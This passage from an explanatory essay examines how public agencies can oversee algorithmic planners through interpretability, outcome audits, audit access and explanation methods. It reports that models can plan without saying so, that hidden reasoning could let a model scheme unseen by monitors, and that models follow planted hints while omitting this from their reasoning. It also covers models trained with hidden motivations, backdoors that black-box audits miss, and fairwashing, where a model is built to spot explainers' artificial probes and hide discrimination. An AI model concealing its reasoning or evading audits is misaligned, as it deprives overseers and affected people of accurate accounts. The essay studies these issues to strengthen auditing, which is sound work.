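More recent work suggests that planning varies a lot between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of planned rhymes across 23 openly available models. Hanna and Ameisen set a stricter test, requiring a model both to settle on a later word and to shape the words before it to fit. They used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" only if it is going to write "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models whose workings they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen warn that such unwritten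 planning could let a model scheme without alerting the people who monitor it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows how easily a probe could mislead an auditor. In large models from three families, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. The swap had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B because they kept relying on the last word of the first line.

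Specialists also have a new way to look for goals. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that translates a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes the description, and another tries to rebuild the activations from it. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

Anthropic tested the method on a model it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which led to dozens of odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Without seeing the training data, an auditor using the method identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The method's descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for independent evidence before fully trusting them.

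### When a planner writes out its reasoning

Planners built on language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. C could read the reasoning without a specialist's help, and it can affect the decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one advising against naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The insertions influenced the answers, but the models didn't disclose this.

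A model's account of its own method can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. Its activations showed that it had estimated the total, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two.

Researchers can measure the faithfulness of written reasoning by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint admits it. In the housing example, the hint might be a note that a councillor favours B. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 openly available models and 10,506 cases in which a model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning and the answer shown to the user diverged in 55.4% of these cases, ranging from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some of the hinted answers may have been ordinary mistakes, so the hint may not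 have influenced every case.

The result also depends on what researchers count as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) counts reasoning as faithful only if it shows that the answer depended on the hint, so mentioning the hint and dismissing it isn't enough. Three other language models judge this from at most 4,000 characters of the reasoning, so they could miss an admission elsewhere in it.

A housing office that used such a planner should therefore keep the full reasoning for auditors, as well as the answer it sends to applicants. But it shouldn't assume that the reasoning includes everything that mattered. If the office suspects that the councillor's note influenced the decision, it can run the case several times with the note and several times without it. A consistent difference in the results would show that the note mattered, even if it never appeared in the reasoning.

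### What regulators could do with the findings

These methods would add little for a planner like the one in the housing example, because its only learned part is the prediction model, which doesn't plan. Reading plans from activations would become useful if the office trained a network to make the allocations or gave the job to a language model.

Researchers have so far explained small networks in much more detail than large ones. They can describe most of the planning process in the Sokoban network, some important pathways in the chess network, and selected examples in language models. To study Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues had to build a more readable substitute with 30 million features, which copies the original imperfectly.

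Besides size, auditors face the problem of knowing what to probe for. Researchers could guess this for Sokoban and chess because both have clear rules and known solutions, but a housing planner might represent applicants in ways its auditors would not think to test for.

Regulators would also need a way to check the specialists. Danaher's worry about experts whose explanations nobody else can challenge applies strongly here, since few judges or councillors could assess a claim about activations. Interventions can partly solve this problem. If a specialist claims to have found where the planner stores its decision to hold a flat, the regulator can ask the specialist to predict what changing it will do. Anyone can see whether the prediction comes true, although a correct prediction doesn't prove that the whole explanation is right.

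Other specialists can check the work too, if they have access to the network. Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner's tests on new chess puzzles and discovered what the original findings left out. They could do this because the network and the code were public. By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues worked for the company that made the model they studied. That doesn't make their findings wrong, but a regulator would want people outside the company to reproduce them.

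Even a perfect account of the mechanism might not give C a reason for the refusal. C might learn that activity representing B had suppressed activity representing C, which explains how the planner chose but not why the choice was appropriate. Knowing the planner's goal would be more useful. Suppose the office said it was maximising the number of people still housed after a year, but specialists found that the network favoured whoever could move in soonest. Councillors could object to that without understanding the network's activations.

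If the specialists found that the goal matched the official one, the office would still have to defend that goal. It would also have to check the planner's decisions, because a network can compute the right answer and then output a different one, as Leela has done.

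## The case for overseeing goals and results instead of mechanisms

Some writers argue that people can oversee a planner without understanding its inner workings. On their view, a council can decide what the planner should maximise, and auditors can check what happens to the people it houses and refuses. Insisting on interpretability could do harm if it kept an office from using a planner that housed more people.

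### Kroll's argument that inscrutability is a choice

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* (2018) that no software system is wholly inscrutable. People build each system for a purpose, choose a method, and decide that it works well enough to use. Overseers can ask them for their reasons and can measure the system's inputs, outputs, and effects on people.

Kroll wants the questions about design to cover the whole process, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered, and why they rejected them. He also wants to ask whether a harmful result would have occurred under every alternative or only under the chosen one. The housing office, for example, would have to say how accurate the predictions had to be before it started using them.

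Engineers of aircraft and medical devices already work this way. They begin with properties that must always hold, such as a pilot's control moving the right part of the wing, and design the machine around them. They then write an "assurance case", a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the machine works as intended. A housing planner could have fixed properties too, such as never offering a wheelchair user a flat up a flight of stairs.

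If a supplier says that nobody can know why its planner refused C, Kroll answers that somebody chose to use it anyway. He calls it malpractice to apply inadequate technology and then blame its complexity for the results. But he admits that almost nobody has worked out what counts as sufficiently responsible behaviour, so a court would struggle to apply this standard today.

One of Kroll's examples suggests that overseers still need to know something about the mechanism. A lender's model might learn that well-dressed people repay their loans. Kroll says reviewers should reject such a model because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, but they can't do that unless they know the model uses clothing. This is easy to find out if clothing is a column in the data and much harder if the model works from photographs. Kroll's argument therefore doesn't refute Danaher's demand that citizens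 be able to scrutinise the factors a tax algorithm uses, at least as it applies to auditors.

### Whether critics apply a double standard

Human officials are opaque too. Nobody can trace a housing officer's decision through the officer's brain, and people often misjudge their own motives or invent reasons afterwards. The law still accepts a statement of reasons, such as which facts counted and how heavily. According to *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, several researchers conclude that simplified reasons should also be enough for software. On this view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides. The office would have to tell C the main factors behind the refusal, but would not have to explain the network's activations.

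*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a similar argument about medicine by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work. A hospital that insists on a readable model harms its patients if they get worse diagnoses as a result.

The main reply is that comparing a brain with a neural network leaves out the institutions a human official works in. A housing officer is answerable because they have to write down their reasons, colleagues can question those reasons, and a tribunal can overturn the decision. The duty to justify decisions belongs to the organisation, so it still applies when the organisation buys software.

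Defenders of the double-standard argument answer that these safeguards are weaker than they look. Appeals are often limited to narrow points of law, and higher courts rarely overrule a trial judge on which witnesses to believe. Defenders could also correctly add that a tribunal can overturn a planner's decision as easily as an officer's. But the tribunal would need enough information to tell whether the decision was wrong, and an officer can at least answer its questions.

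*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who explain themselves often go on to act in ways that fit the explanation. An officer who tells C that the office puts families first may feel bound to do so next time. A separate program that explains a planner's output has no such effect on the planner. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* adds that calling this kind of explanation "reasons" may lead people to rely on it too much, because a black-box model has no recognisable concerns or beliefs for reasons to express.

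*Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* responds that the law requires reasons that justify a decision, which black-box software could plausibly supply. But a good justification can accompany a decision made on other grounds. This also happens with people, which is a reason to check both human and automated decisions against the record.

### How predictable caseworkers are

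In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) tested how far simple rules could account for human decisions. They used records from St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014, when caseworkers had no formula for deciding what help to give homeless households. They trained decision trees with at most four levels to predict the type of help each household received.

Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a household that got a certain kind of help above one that didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The short trees scored 0.76 for emergency shelter and 0.87 for transitional housing, a more intensive form of help. Models that combined 100 or more small trees scored 0.95 and 0.94. Overall, the short trees correctly predicted 9,481 of 12,546 decisions, about 76%.

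Pokharel and colleagues treat the other 24% as discretion. Caseworkers mostly used it for less vulnerable households. They gave transitional housing to 688 households for which the trees predicted a shelter, and these households stood to gain more from it than a random selection of households. They sent another 749 to a shelter when the trees predicted transitional housing, and these households didn't stand to lose significantly more than a random selection. Another model estimated these gains and losses.

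The results weaken the claim that human decisions are as opaque as a neural network. Caseworkers were consistent, and a few rules covered most of their decisions. But capturing the rest of the pattern took a much larger model, which is itself hard to interpret.

A rule that predicts a decision may not be the caseworker's reason for it, either. One rule in the trees predicted transitional housing for households headed by men on low incomes who were under 23 or had called the hotline before. The researchers suggest that men may have received priority because of problems such as addiction or disability, so caseworkers may never have thought of sex as a criterion. The researchers found the pattern without questioning the caseworkers, which supports Kroll's view that outsiders can learn a lot from inputs and outputs.

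### Publishing the objective and its weights

Suppose the housing office announces that it considers both how much people would gain from a flat and how likely they are to be homeless in a year's time without one. This says little until the office publishes the weight it gives to each. Let the risks be 0.50 for A and B, 0.70 for C and 0.90 for D, and let the planner rank people by

$$(1-w) \times \text{gain} + w \times \text{risk}$$

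where *w* is the weight on risk. With the same predicted gains as before, the two flats go to different people as *w* rises.

| Weight on risk | Who gets the flats |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | A and B |
| About 9% to 35% | A and C |
| Above about 35% | C and D |

Councillors can debate this table without knowing how the model made its predictions, but they may not want to. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy, observes in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* that politicians often reach agreement by leaving their aims vague. They can set up emergency loans for businesses without deciding whether the purpose is to save jobs or to get the money back. Software needs an exact objective, so automating the loans would force them to choose.

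Coyle thinks such openness would be uncomfortable and might not resolve the conflict. But someone has to choose the weight even if it is kept secret. For example, the government didn't publicly state beforehand that it wanted the algorithm that set British A-level grades to prevent grade inflation. Coyle suggests that if it had, statisticians might have warned of the consequences. The algorithm also left out small classes, so many pupils at private schools escaped the downgrading.

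Pamuk gives another example of why officials should explain a system's goals. In 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to search social media for foreign students who supported terrorist groups, and revoke their visas. Pamuk argues that telling a student which phrases to avoid would discourage free speech and leave the policy unexamined. The public would learn more from how officials defined support for terrorism, and how they weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a real sympathiser.

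### Records, registers and made-up cases

Overseers also need to know that a system exists. A public register can list each planner an authority uses, along with its purpose, objective, data, responsible official and past audit results.

For each run, the office should save the applicants' data, the version of the software, any random numbers it used, the resulting plan and any changes officials made. Kroll points out that engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses chance. An auditor with these records can run last March's allocation again and check that it produces the same plan.

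Auditors can also test the system with made-up cases. They might copy C's file, change only the surname, and see whether C's place changes. In a planning system they have to keep the other applicants the same, or they won't know whether the surname or the competition caused the change. They should also note who loses a flat when C gains one.

### An audit of the housing planner

An outcome audit checks a system's results across many cases. Suppose the office has housed 500 people and followed them for a year. The model had predicted each person's chance of still having a home at the end of the year if they got a flat. The auditor compares those predictions with what happened and calculates a 95% interval for each age group:

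$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in the group and *p̂* is the share of them who still have a home. If auditors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

| Age | People housed | Average prediction | Still housed after a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and over | 400 | 80% | 324 (81%) | 77.2% to 84.8% |
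| Under 25 | 100 | 70% | 78 (78%) | 69.9% to 86.1% |

The model's predictions for young people seem eight percentage points too low, but the interval just includes 70%, so the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, C is under 25, and the model's prediction of how C would do without a flat is right, C's predicted gain should be 0.46 instead of 0.38, which would put C ahead of both A and B.

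To have an 80% chance of detecting an error this large, the auditor would need results for about 240 young people. Detecting an error of two points, the gap between B and C, with the same probability would require results for about 4,000. An office that houses 100 young people a year would take 40 years to collect that many. Checking more groups also increases the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests 20 groups this way should expect about one false alarm even if the model is perfectly accurate.

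The auditor also has to choose what to compare. ProPublica compared false alarms when it examined COMPAS, and found that the tool wrongly rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Kroll explains that this gap follows mathematically when the two groups have different arrest rates and a given score must mean the same risk for everyone. A tool can therefore pass the kind of test in the table and fail ProPublica's. People have to decide which kind of error matters more before they can use an audit to judge whether a system is fair.

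The housing audit is also weak because it covers only people who got flats. If the model underrates some young people so badly that they never get a flat, nobody will find out how well they would have done in one. To address this, the office could allocate a few flats by lottery among applicants close to the cut-off. Since only chance would separate the winners from the losers, comparing them a year later would show how much difference a flat makes. Choosing at random does little harm when the candidates are as close as B and C.

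The office could also test the whole planner against a short tree or its old method by randomly assigning each month or district to one of them. Randomly assigning individual applicants would muddle the results, because the methods would draw on the same flats and each allocation would reduce what was left for the others.

### What outcome audits miss

Audits are bad at finding rare failures. If an auditor checks 3,000 decisions and finds no serious mistake, serious mistakes could still occur in as many as one in 1,000 decisions. Some failures are also hard to imagine in advance. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's self-driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway.

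An audit can also be out of date by the time it is finished. The housing audit has to wait a year for its results, so if rents jump in the meantime, it measures how the planner performed at the old rents. If the planner does worse at the new rents, regular audits would eventually show it, but only after the office had made many more decisions.

An audit also cannot detect a harm that nobody measures. The office counts people who still have a home, so its figures would look good even if it kept housing parents an hour away from their children's schools. The people affected are the most likely to notice this, which is a reason to ask them what the audit should cover.

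Another mistake is to audit the software and not the final decisions. Buijsman describes an experiment in which 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with AI help. Those whose AI was 85% accurate did worse than those whose AI was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. If housing officers review the planner's recommendations, auditors have to measure the officers' final decisions.

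Even a good audit achieves nothing if nobody acts on it. Coyle says governments do surprisingly little systematic monitoring of what their policies achieve, despite plenty of guidance on how to do it. Kroll accepts that a system can stay opaque in practice because the authorities ignore the data they have.

This position is hardest to defend to a person who asks "why me?". An audit might show that the model is accurate for young people on average, but its prediction for C could still be wrong by enough to lose C the flat. Buijsman argues that publishing a system's goals, accuracy and biases helps people challenge the system as a whole but not a single decision. C might agree with all the facts in the file and still dispute how the planner weighed them. According to *Justifiability and AI*, individual justifications seem particularly important when decisions distribute scarce resources, such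 as medical care.

Buijsman proposes keeping opaque software away from tasks where its output is nearly the same as the decision. Officials could use it for support as long as they could explain the decision without it. This would rule out many learned planning systems, since they produce the allocation itself.

### What auditors need to see

So far the auditor has needed only data and the ability to run the planner. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that this is too little. They distinguish several kinds of access:

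- **Black-box access** lets auditors choose inputs and see the outputs.
- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view of the inside, such as some of the activations.
- **White-box access** lets them examine everything inside the model and retrain it.
- **Outside-the-box access** covers the training data, source code, documents and results of the developer's own tests.

An AI system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the results of a black-box audit depend on which ones the auditor picks. A developer who knows the test cases can fix those answers without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also can't test the system's parts separately in a black-box audit. White-box access lets them search for failures more efficiently and look for the causes. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to protect trade secrets, such as letting auditors run any test on a model without being able to copy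 it.

Testing only inputs and outputs, or black-box testing, has advantages too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing works for any kind of model, is easy to repeat, and shows how the system actually behaves. That argument is compatible with what Casper and colleagues say, and leaves open when auditors need more access. They need more when looking for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, because black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding them, as *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports.

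Auditors rarely get this much access to the most advanced general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outsiders can often only send queries, and that they need the developer's permission even for that. Regulators may have no more access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes an outside regulator called in after an incident as the typical example of an investigator with only black-box access. An organisation that uses another company's model typically has its own logs but not the model's internals or training data.

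A housing office that bought its planner could easily be in that position, able to show an auditor its own records but not how the supplier trained the model or what alternatives the supplier rejected. Kroll's approach depends on that information, so overseeing goals and results works only if the contract makes the supplier disclose it.

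## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An office that can't get documents from its supplier can still run software that explains the planner's decisions. Defenders of complex planners expect these explanations to help people find mistakes. Suppose C owes £3,000 in rent, and the office says that C would have got a flat if the debt had been only £1,000.

This explanation could fail C in three ways. It could be false because the model relied on C's postcode. It could be true but not show how the model would treat any other file, including one with arrears of £900. Or it could describe the model well, while the model is wrong about what arrears mean for C.

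### When the explanation misdescribes the model

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four benchmarks in 2022. The methods' feature rankings had median correlations below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The methods often calculate different things, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. SHAP compares C with the average applicant, while another method might measure the effect of a tiny change in C's file. Arrears could matter a lot by one measure and little by the other. But if C gets only one ranking, C may not know what it measures.

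*XALIGN* (2026) found the same problem when it compared two versions of SHAP with LIME, a method that fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions for made-up cases similar to the real one. The methods sometimes disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against a result. *XALIGN* treats such disagreement as a reason for an analyst to investigate further before relying on an explanation.

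Technical choices that seem harmless can also change an explanation. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers kept the prediction model fixed and replaced the exact values of one feature with bands, as an office might replace ages with age groups. In up to 94% of cases, the SHAP shares changed substantially although the predicted class stayed the same. The sizes of the shares changed more than their order, so it would be safer to tell C which feature mattered most than to give exact shares. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that models of different types can make the same predictions but get different SHAP attributions. An office that changed its software could therefore give C different reasons for the same refusal.

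A dishonest model owner can exploit this flexibility. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, traces the idea of "fairwashing" to work by Aïvodji and colleagues in 2019. In fairwashing, the owner of an unfair model builds a second model that gives nearly the same answers but looks fair, and shows auditors the second model instead.

In 2020, Slack and colleagues found a way to fool the explanation methods SHAP and LIME. Both methods feed the model made-up records, many of which don't resemble any real person's. A model can be designed to discriminate against real applicants but ignore the forbidden feature whenever a record looks artificial, so the explanations make that feature seem unimportant.

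According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), researchers have proposed several ways to detect fairwashing, but none can eliminate it in general. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues and tested a measure of explanation quality called AXE, which always scored the correct explanation above the misleading ones. AXE could help an auditor compare several explanations, but an applicant usually gets only one.

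An owner can also mislead people without saying anything false. If either lower arrears or a different postcode would have got C a flat, the office can mention only the arrears.

Auditors are safer if they don't rely on the owner's explanations. They can instead test the planner with altered copies of real applicants' files, which still look real, so a cheating model would be less likely to detect the test.

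### When an accurate explanation reveals almost nothing

Now suppose the office is honest and its software makes no errors. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be doing. Their test has four steps:

1. Start with every model the office might be using, as far as C knows. This might be all decision trees, for example.
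2. Keep the models that would have made the same prediction for C. Call this set *F*<sub>predict</sub>.
3. From these, keep the models that would also have produced the same explanation. Call this smaller set *F*<sub>explain</sub>.
4. Pick a random group *S* of other possible applicants, and compare the predictions that the models in each set could make for them.

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough group,

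$$\Pr\big(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\big) > 0$$

*F*|*<sub>S</sub>* means all the combinations of predictions that models in *F* could make for the group. An explanation passes if there is any chance that it rules out even one combination. If it fails, C has learned nothing about how the model treats anyone else or would treat C after a small change in circumstances.

In the arrears example, what C can conclude depends on what C already knows about the model. If C knows that the model has a single cut-off for arrears, C can conclude that the cut-off lies between £1,000 and £3,000, and that the model would also have accepted £900. If the model could have more than one cut-off, it might accept £1,000 and refuse £900.

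C would learn more if the office could guarantee that £1,000 was the closest figure that would have changed the result. Every whole-pound figure from £1,001 to £4,999 would then lead to a refusal, however complicated the model was. But most software only searches for a nearby figure and can't give this guarantee. The table sets out the main results for SHAP and counterfactuals.

| Explanation | If the model could be a tree of any depth | What would make it informative |
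|---|---|---|
| SHAP shares | Uninformative | A known limit on the tree's depth |
| A counterfactual that may not be the closest | Uninformative | A known limit on the tree's depth |
| The closest possible counterfactual | Informative | Nothing more |

SHAP fails for trees of unlimited size because such a tree can treat extremely small groups of people differently. Someone could produce the required SHAP shares by altering the tree only where nobody in the sample falls, which would leave every prediction for the sample unchanged. The same method works against any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them wouldn't help.

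These results are about certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether a user who has seen many explanations could dismiss some models as very unlikely. Their proofs also assume that features are continuous numbers, so they don't directly cover files made up mostly of yes-or-no facts. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can still give useful hints, for example to a programmer looking for bugs.

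The results partly support Rudin, since C can rely on these explanations only if C knows that the model is simple in some respect. But the model doesn't have to be readable. A tree with a limit of 20 tests per person could have more than a million leaves, and SHAP would still pass. Passing requires so little that it is only weak evidence that an explanation is useful.

### What applicants and doctors might wrongly conclude

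People use explanations to answer practical questions, such as what to do before applying again. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people can answer such questions using counterfactuals and SHAP.

They imagine a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in the bank. A lender refuses her a loan and says she would need a balance of $14,000. She decides to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is older and earns more, and that saving extra won't hurt her chances, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. The researchers illustrate the problem with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, in which going further in the suggested direction turns an acceptance back into a refusal.

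SHAP can mislead a doctor in a similar way. A chart of many patients' SHAP shares for age may slope upwards, which suggests that a patient's predicted risk would be higher if they were older. The researchers give an example of a patient for whom the chart slopes upwards, but whose predicted risk falls when only age increases. This can happen because changing age also changes the shares of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

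Their remedy is an "explanation card", which states what the reader can and can't conclude. One card advises an applicant with no savings to save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice holds for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a current account, and that changing jobs or having more or fewer dependants might alter the result. The SHAP card shows how the predictions for the 50 most similar patients would change with age. If they vary widely, the doctor knows not to read the chart as a guide to risk.

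Günther and colleagues prove that counterfactuals become informative when the provider states a region in which they hold. The region could be tiny, but the card would show that. The researchers identified the likely misunderstandings by reasoning and did not test the cards on applicants or doctors, so nobody yet knows whether the cards would prevent mistakes.

A planner would need a card with an extra condition, because a change that would have got C a flat this month might not be enough next month.

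### Why a nearby error is not enough

A good explanation of a model doesn't show that the model is right. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define what it means for a decision to be wrong. Their definitions suit a bank that wants to lend only to people who will repay:

$$d^* = y, \qquad d(x) = \begin{cases}1 & p(x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}, \qquad \hat d(\tilde x) = \begin{cases}1 & \hat p(\tilde x) > \tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

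In each case, 1 means a loan and 0 a refusal. The value of *y* is 1 if the person would repay, *x* is the true facts about them, and *p*(*x*) is the true probability that a person with those facts repays. The bank lends when the probability of repayment is above τ. It doesn't know *p* and may not have the right facts, so it uses an estimate *p̂* and the recorded facts *x̃*.

A refusal is wrong about the outcome if the person would have repaid the loan. It is wrong on the evidence if the true facts and probability would have led to a loan. A refusal can be wrong about the outcome but right on the evidence. For example, if all the evidence suggests that someone will default, the bank is right to refuse them, even if they would have won the lottery and repaid.

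Both standards are harder to apply to a housing planner, because nobody can observe C both with and without a flat. The decision to refuse C could also be wrong only because the prediction for B is too high, and C can't discover that from an explanation of C's own score.

Many people expect a bank to treat very similar applicants alike. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if this expectation is correct for an applicant and a nearby counterfactual, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, because the two cases should get the same decision but get different ones. The theorem can't be used to tell which decision is wrong.

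The table extends a slightly adjusted version of their counterexample. Each applicant has a score equal to their true chance of repaying, and the bank should lend when that chance is above 50%. The bank's faulty model doubles scores below 0.5, and for higher scores it doubles the distance from 1.

| Score | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
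| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Lend | Refuse |
| 0.74 | 74% | 52% | Lend | Lend |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Refuse | Lend |

The applicant with 0.20 finds out that 0.26 would have been enough. This refusal is right, and the error is the loan to the person with 0.26. The applicant with 0.80 finds out that 0.74 would have been enough, and this refusal is wrong. A change of 0.06 would have reversed either decision, although only the second applicant should have had a loan.

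Freiesleben and colleagues found that a decision tree for a well-known German credit dataset refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money would help, but the bank could reply that it should have refused both requests, so the counterfactual alone doesn't show that the refusal was wrong. The example also isn't evidence that good models often behave this way, because this tree performed poorly. It was 16 levels deep and right only 68% of the time, on data in which 70% of people were good risks, so approving everyone would have been slightly more accurate.

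How much this limit matters depends on what the applicant is asking for. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. It counts a decision as contestable if the person affected has enough information to start a review. The German applicant would have a good case for a review, even if the counterfactual couldn't settle what the bank should have decided.

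### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three other kinds of evidence. One is disagreement between equally good models. Suppose the office trains 200 models by the same process, varying only reasonable or arbitrary choices, and C gets a flat under 60 of them. The other 140 are wrong if C should have a flat, and the 60 are wrong if not, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about C. The office would have to rerun the whole allocation with each model, because B's prediction would change too.

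A decision can also be wrong because of an error in the records or the calculation. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because its system has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. Someone may have mistyped a figure, used old data or written the wrong formula. If the bank gave her a counterfactual explanation, that she needed a ratio below a certain number, she could work out that hers was already lower and discover the mistake. But if the explanation was that she needed a larger deposit, she might never find out. Showing her the recorded figures and asking whether they were right would be simpler and more reliable. The bank could then run the system again with the correct figures to see whether the error had changed the decision.

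The remaining kind is a relevant fact that the model did not use. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The model may be accurate for most vegans and still wrong about him. He could use a counterfactual about his diet to argue this, but only if he knew enough medicine to see why it mattered.

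Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using extra facts never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions use those facts as well as possible. Real offices don't have predictions that good. If C produced a job offer that the model couldn't take as an input, an official would have to judge how much it raised C's predicted gain. The official might judge badly, but ignoring the offer could also lead to the wrong decision.

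### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote think counterfactuals would be more useful if people could choose some of them. Software that looks for the smallest change might report that a job applicant, Kenji, would have got the job with another year of experience, but not that he would also have got it if he were white. Kenji needs to know the second fact to challenge the decision.

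Testing each protected characteristic separately might not be enough. A model could reject someone who would have succeeded only if they were both white and male. There are three possible changes to test with two characteristics and 31 with five, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value.

Under Huang and Grote's proposal, people could ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a caseworker. This would make it harder for the model's owner to show them only convenient counterfactuals, and would let them use what they know about their own lives. Kyle Behm, for instance, knew about his bipolar disorder and his good work record, but may not have realised that a personality test could get him rejected because of the disorder. A caseworker could have suggested asking about this.

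The limit on questions partly protects privacy, because someone who could ask unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote accept that an institution might reasonably reject their proposal for reasons such as the cost of caseworkers or the risk that the answers could help people game the system. But they warn against treating counterfactuals as a cheap substitute for this kind of support.

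When a planner allocates housing, the office should let C ask about the constraints and the other applicants' scores as well as C's own file. Otherwise C could use up every question asking about arrears and employment and never learn that the result depended on one flat being step-free. The office could answer such questions without naming anyone.

### Checking an explanation against the law

Someone can also test whether the law allows the stated reason. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) do this for CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. When a county stops someone's benefits, it must send a notice that explains why.

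Their system uses a language model to translate the programme's regulations and the county's explanation into formal logic. Another program, called a solver, checks whether the regulations, the facts, the explanation and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it lists the regulations involved in the conflict.

In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He earned $728.11 a month from a job and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The system compared this with a limit of $2,082 and found the explanation consistent with the law. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" and kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income rule as the source.

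They tested 50 appeal cases in this way, once with the original decision and once with the opposite one. The solver gave the expected answer every time for income, residency, citizenship and resources, and 90% of the time for student status. It was worse at identifying the relevant regulations, with F1 scores from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship (1 is perfect).

This is a fairly easy test. An explanation that someone earns too much obviously can't justify giving them benefits, and real errors are often less obvious. Each test case also depended on a single regulation. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla present the system as a proof of concept and acknowledge that formal rules can't capture all the discretion and exceptions in welfare law.

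The San Diego case also shows why someone has to check the translation. The hearing record gives two monthly income limits for one person, an ordinary one of $1,354 and one of $2,082 for people who qualify under a broader category. This man's income exceeded both. For someone with $1,700 a month, eligibility would depend on which limit applied, and a system that used the wrong one could approve a bad explanation.

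Even a correct check of an explanation does not establish whether the decision was right. The county may have made the right decision but explained it badly, or given an explanation that passes for a decision based on a wrong figure. A housing office could use such a check to catch a letter saying C was refused a flat for not being a veteran when the flat was open to everyone. But if the law lets the office rank people by predicted gain, a letter that gives C's low score as the reason would pass even if the score of 0.38 was wrong.

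## How much performance intelligibility costs

C would depend much less on explanations if the housing office used a rule short enough to read. The office's best reason to refuse would be that such a rule keeps fewer people housed. Rudin argues that readable models usually perform about as well as opaque ones, and defenders of complex planners reply that some problems are exceptions. Researchers can settle this for a particular task by measuring the difference in performance, but studies that seem to do so often measure something else.

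### What to compare

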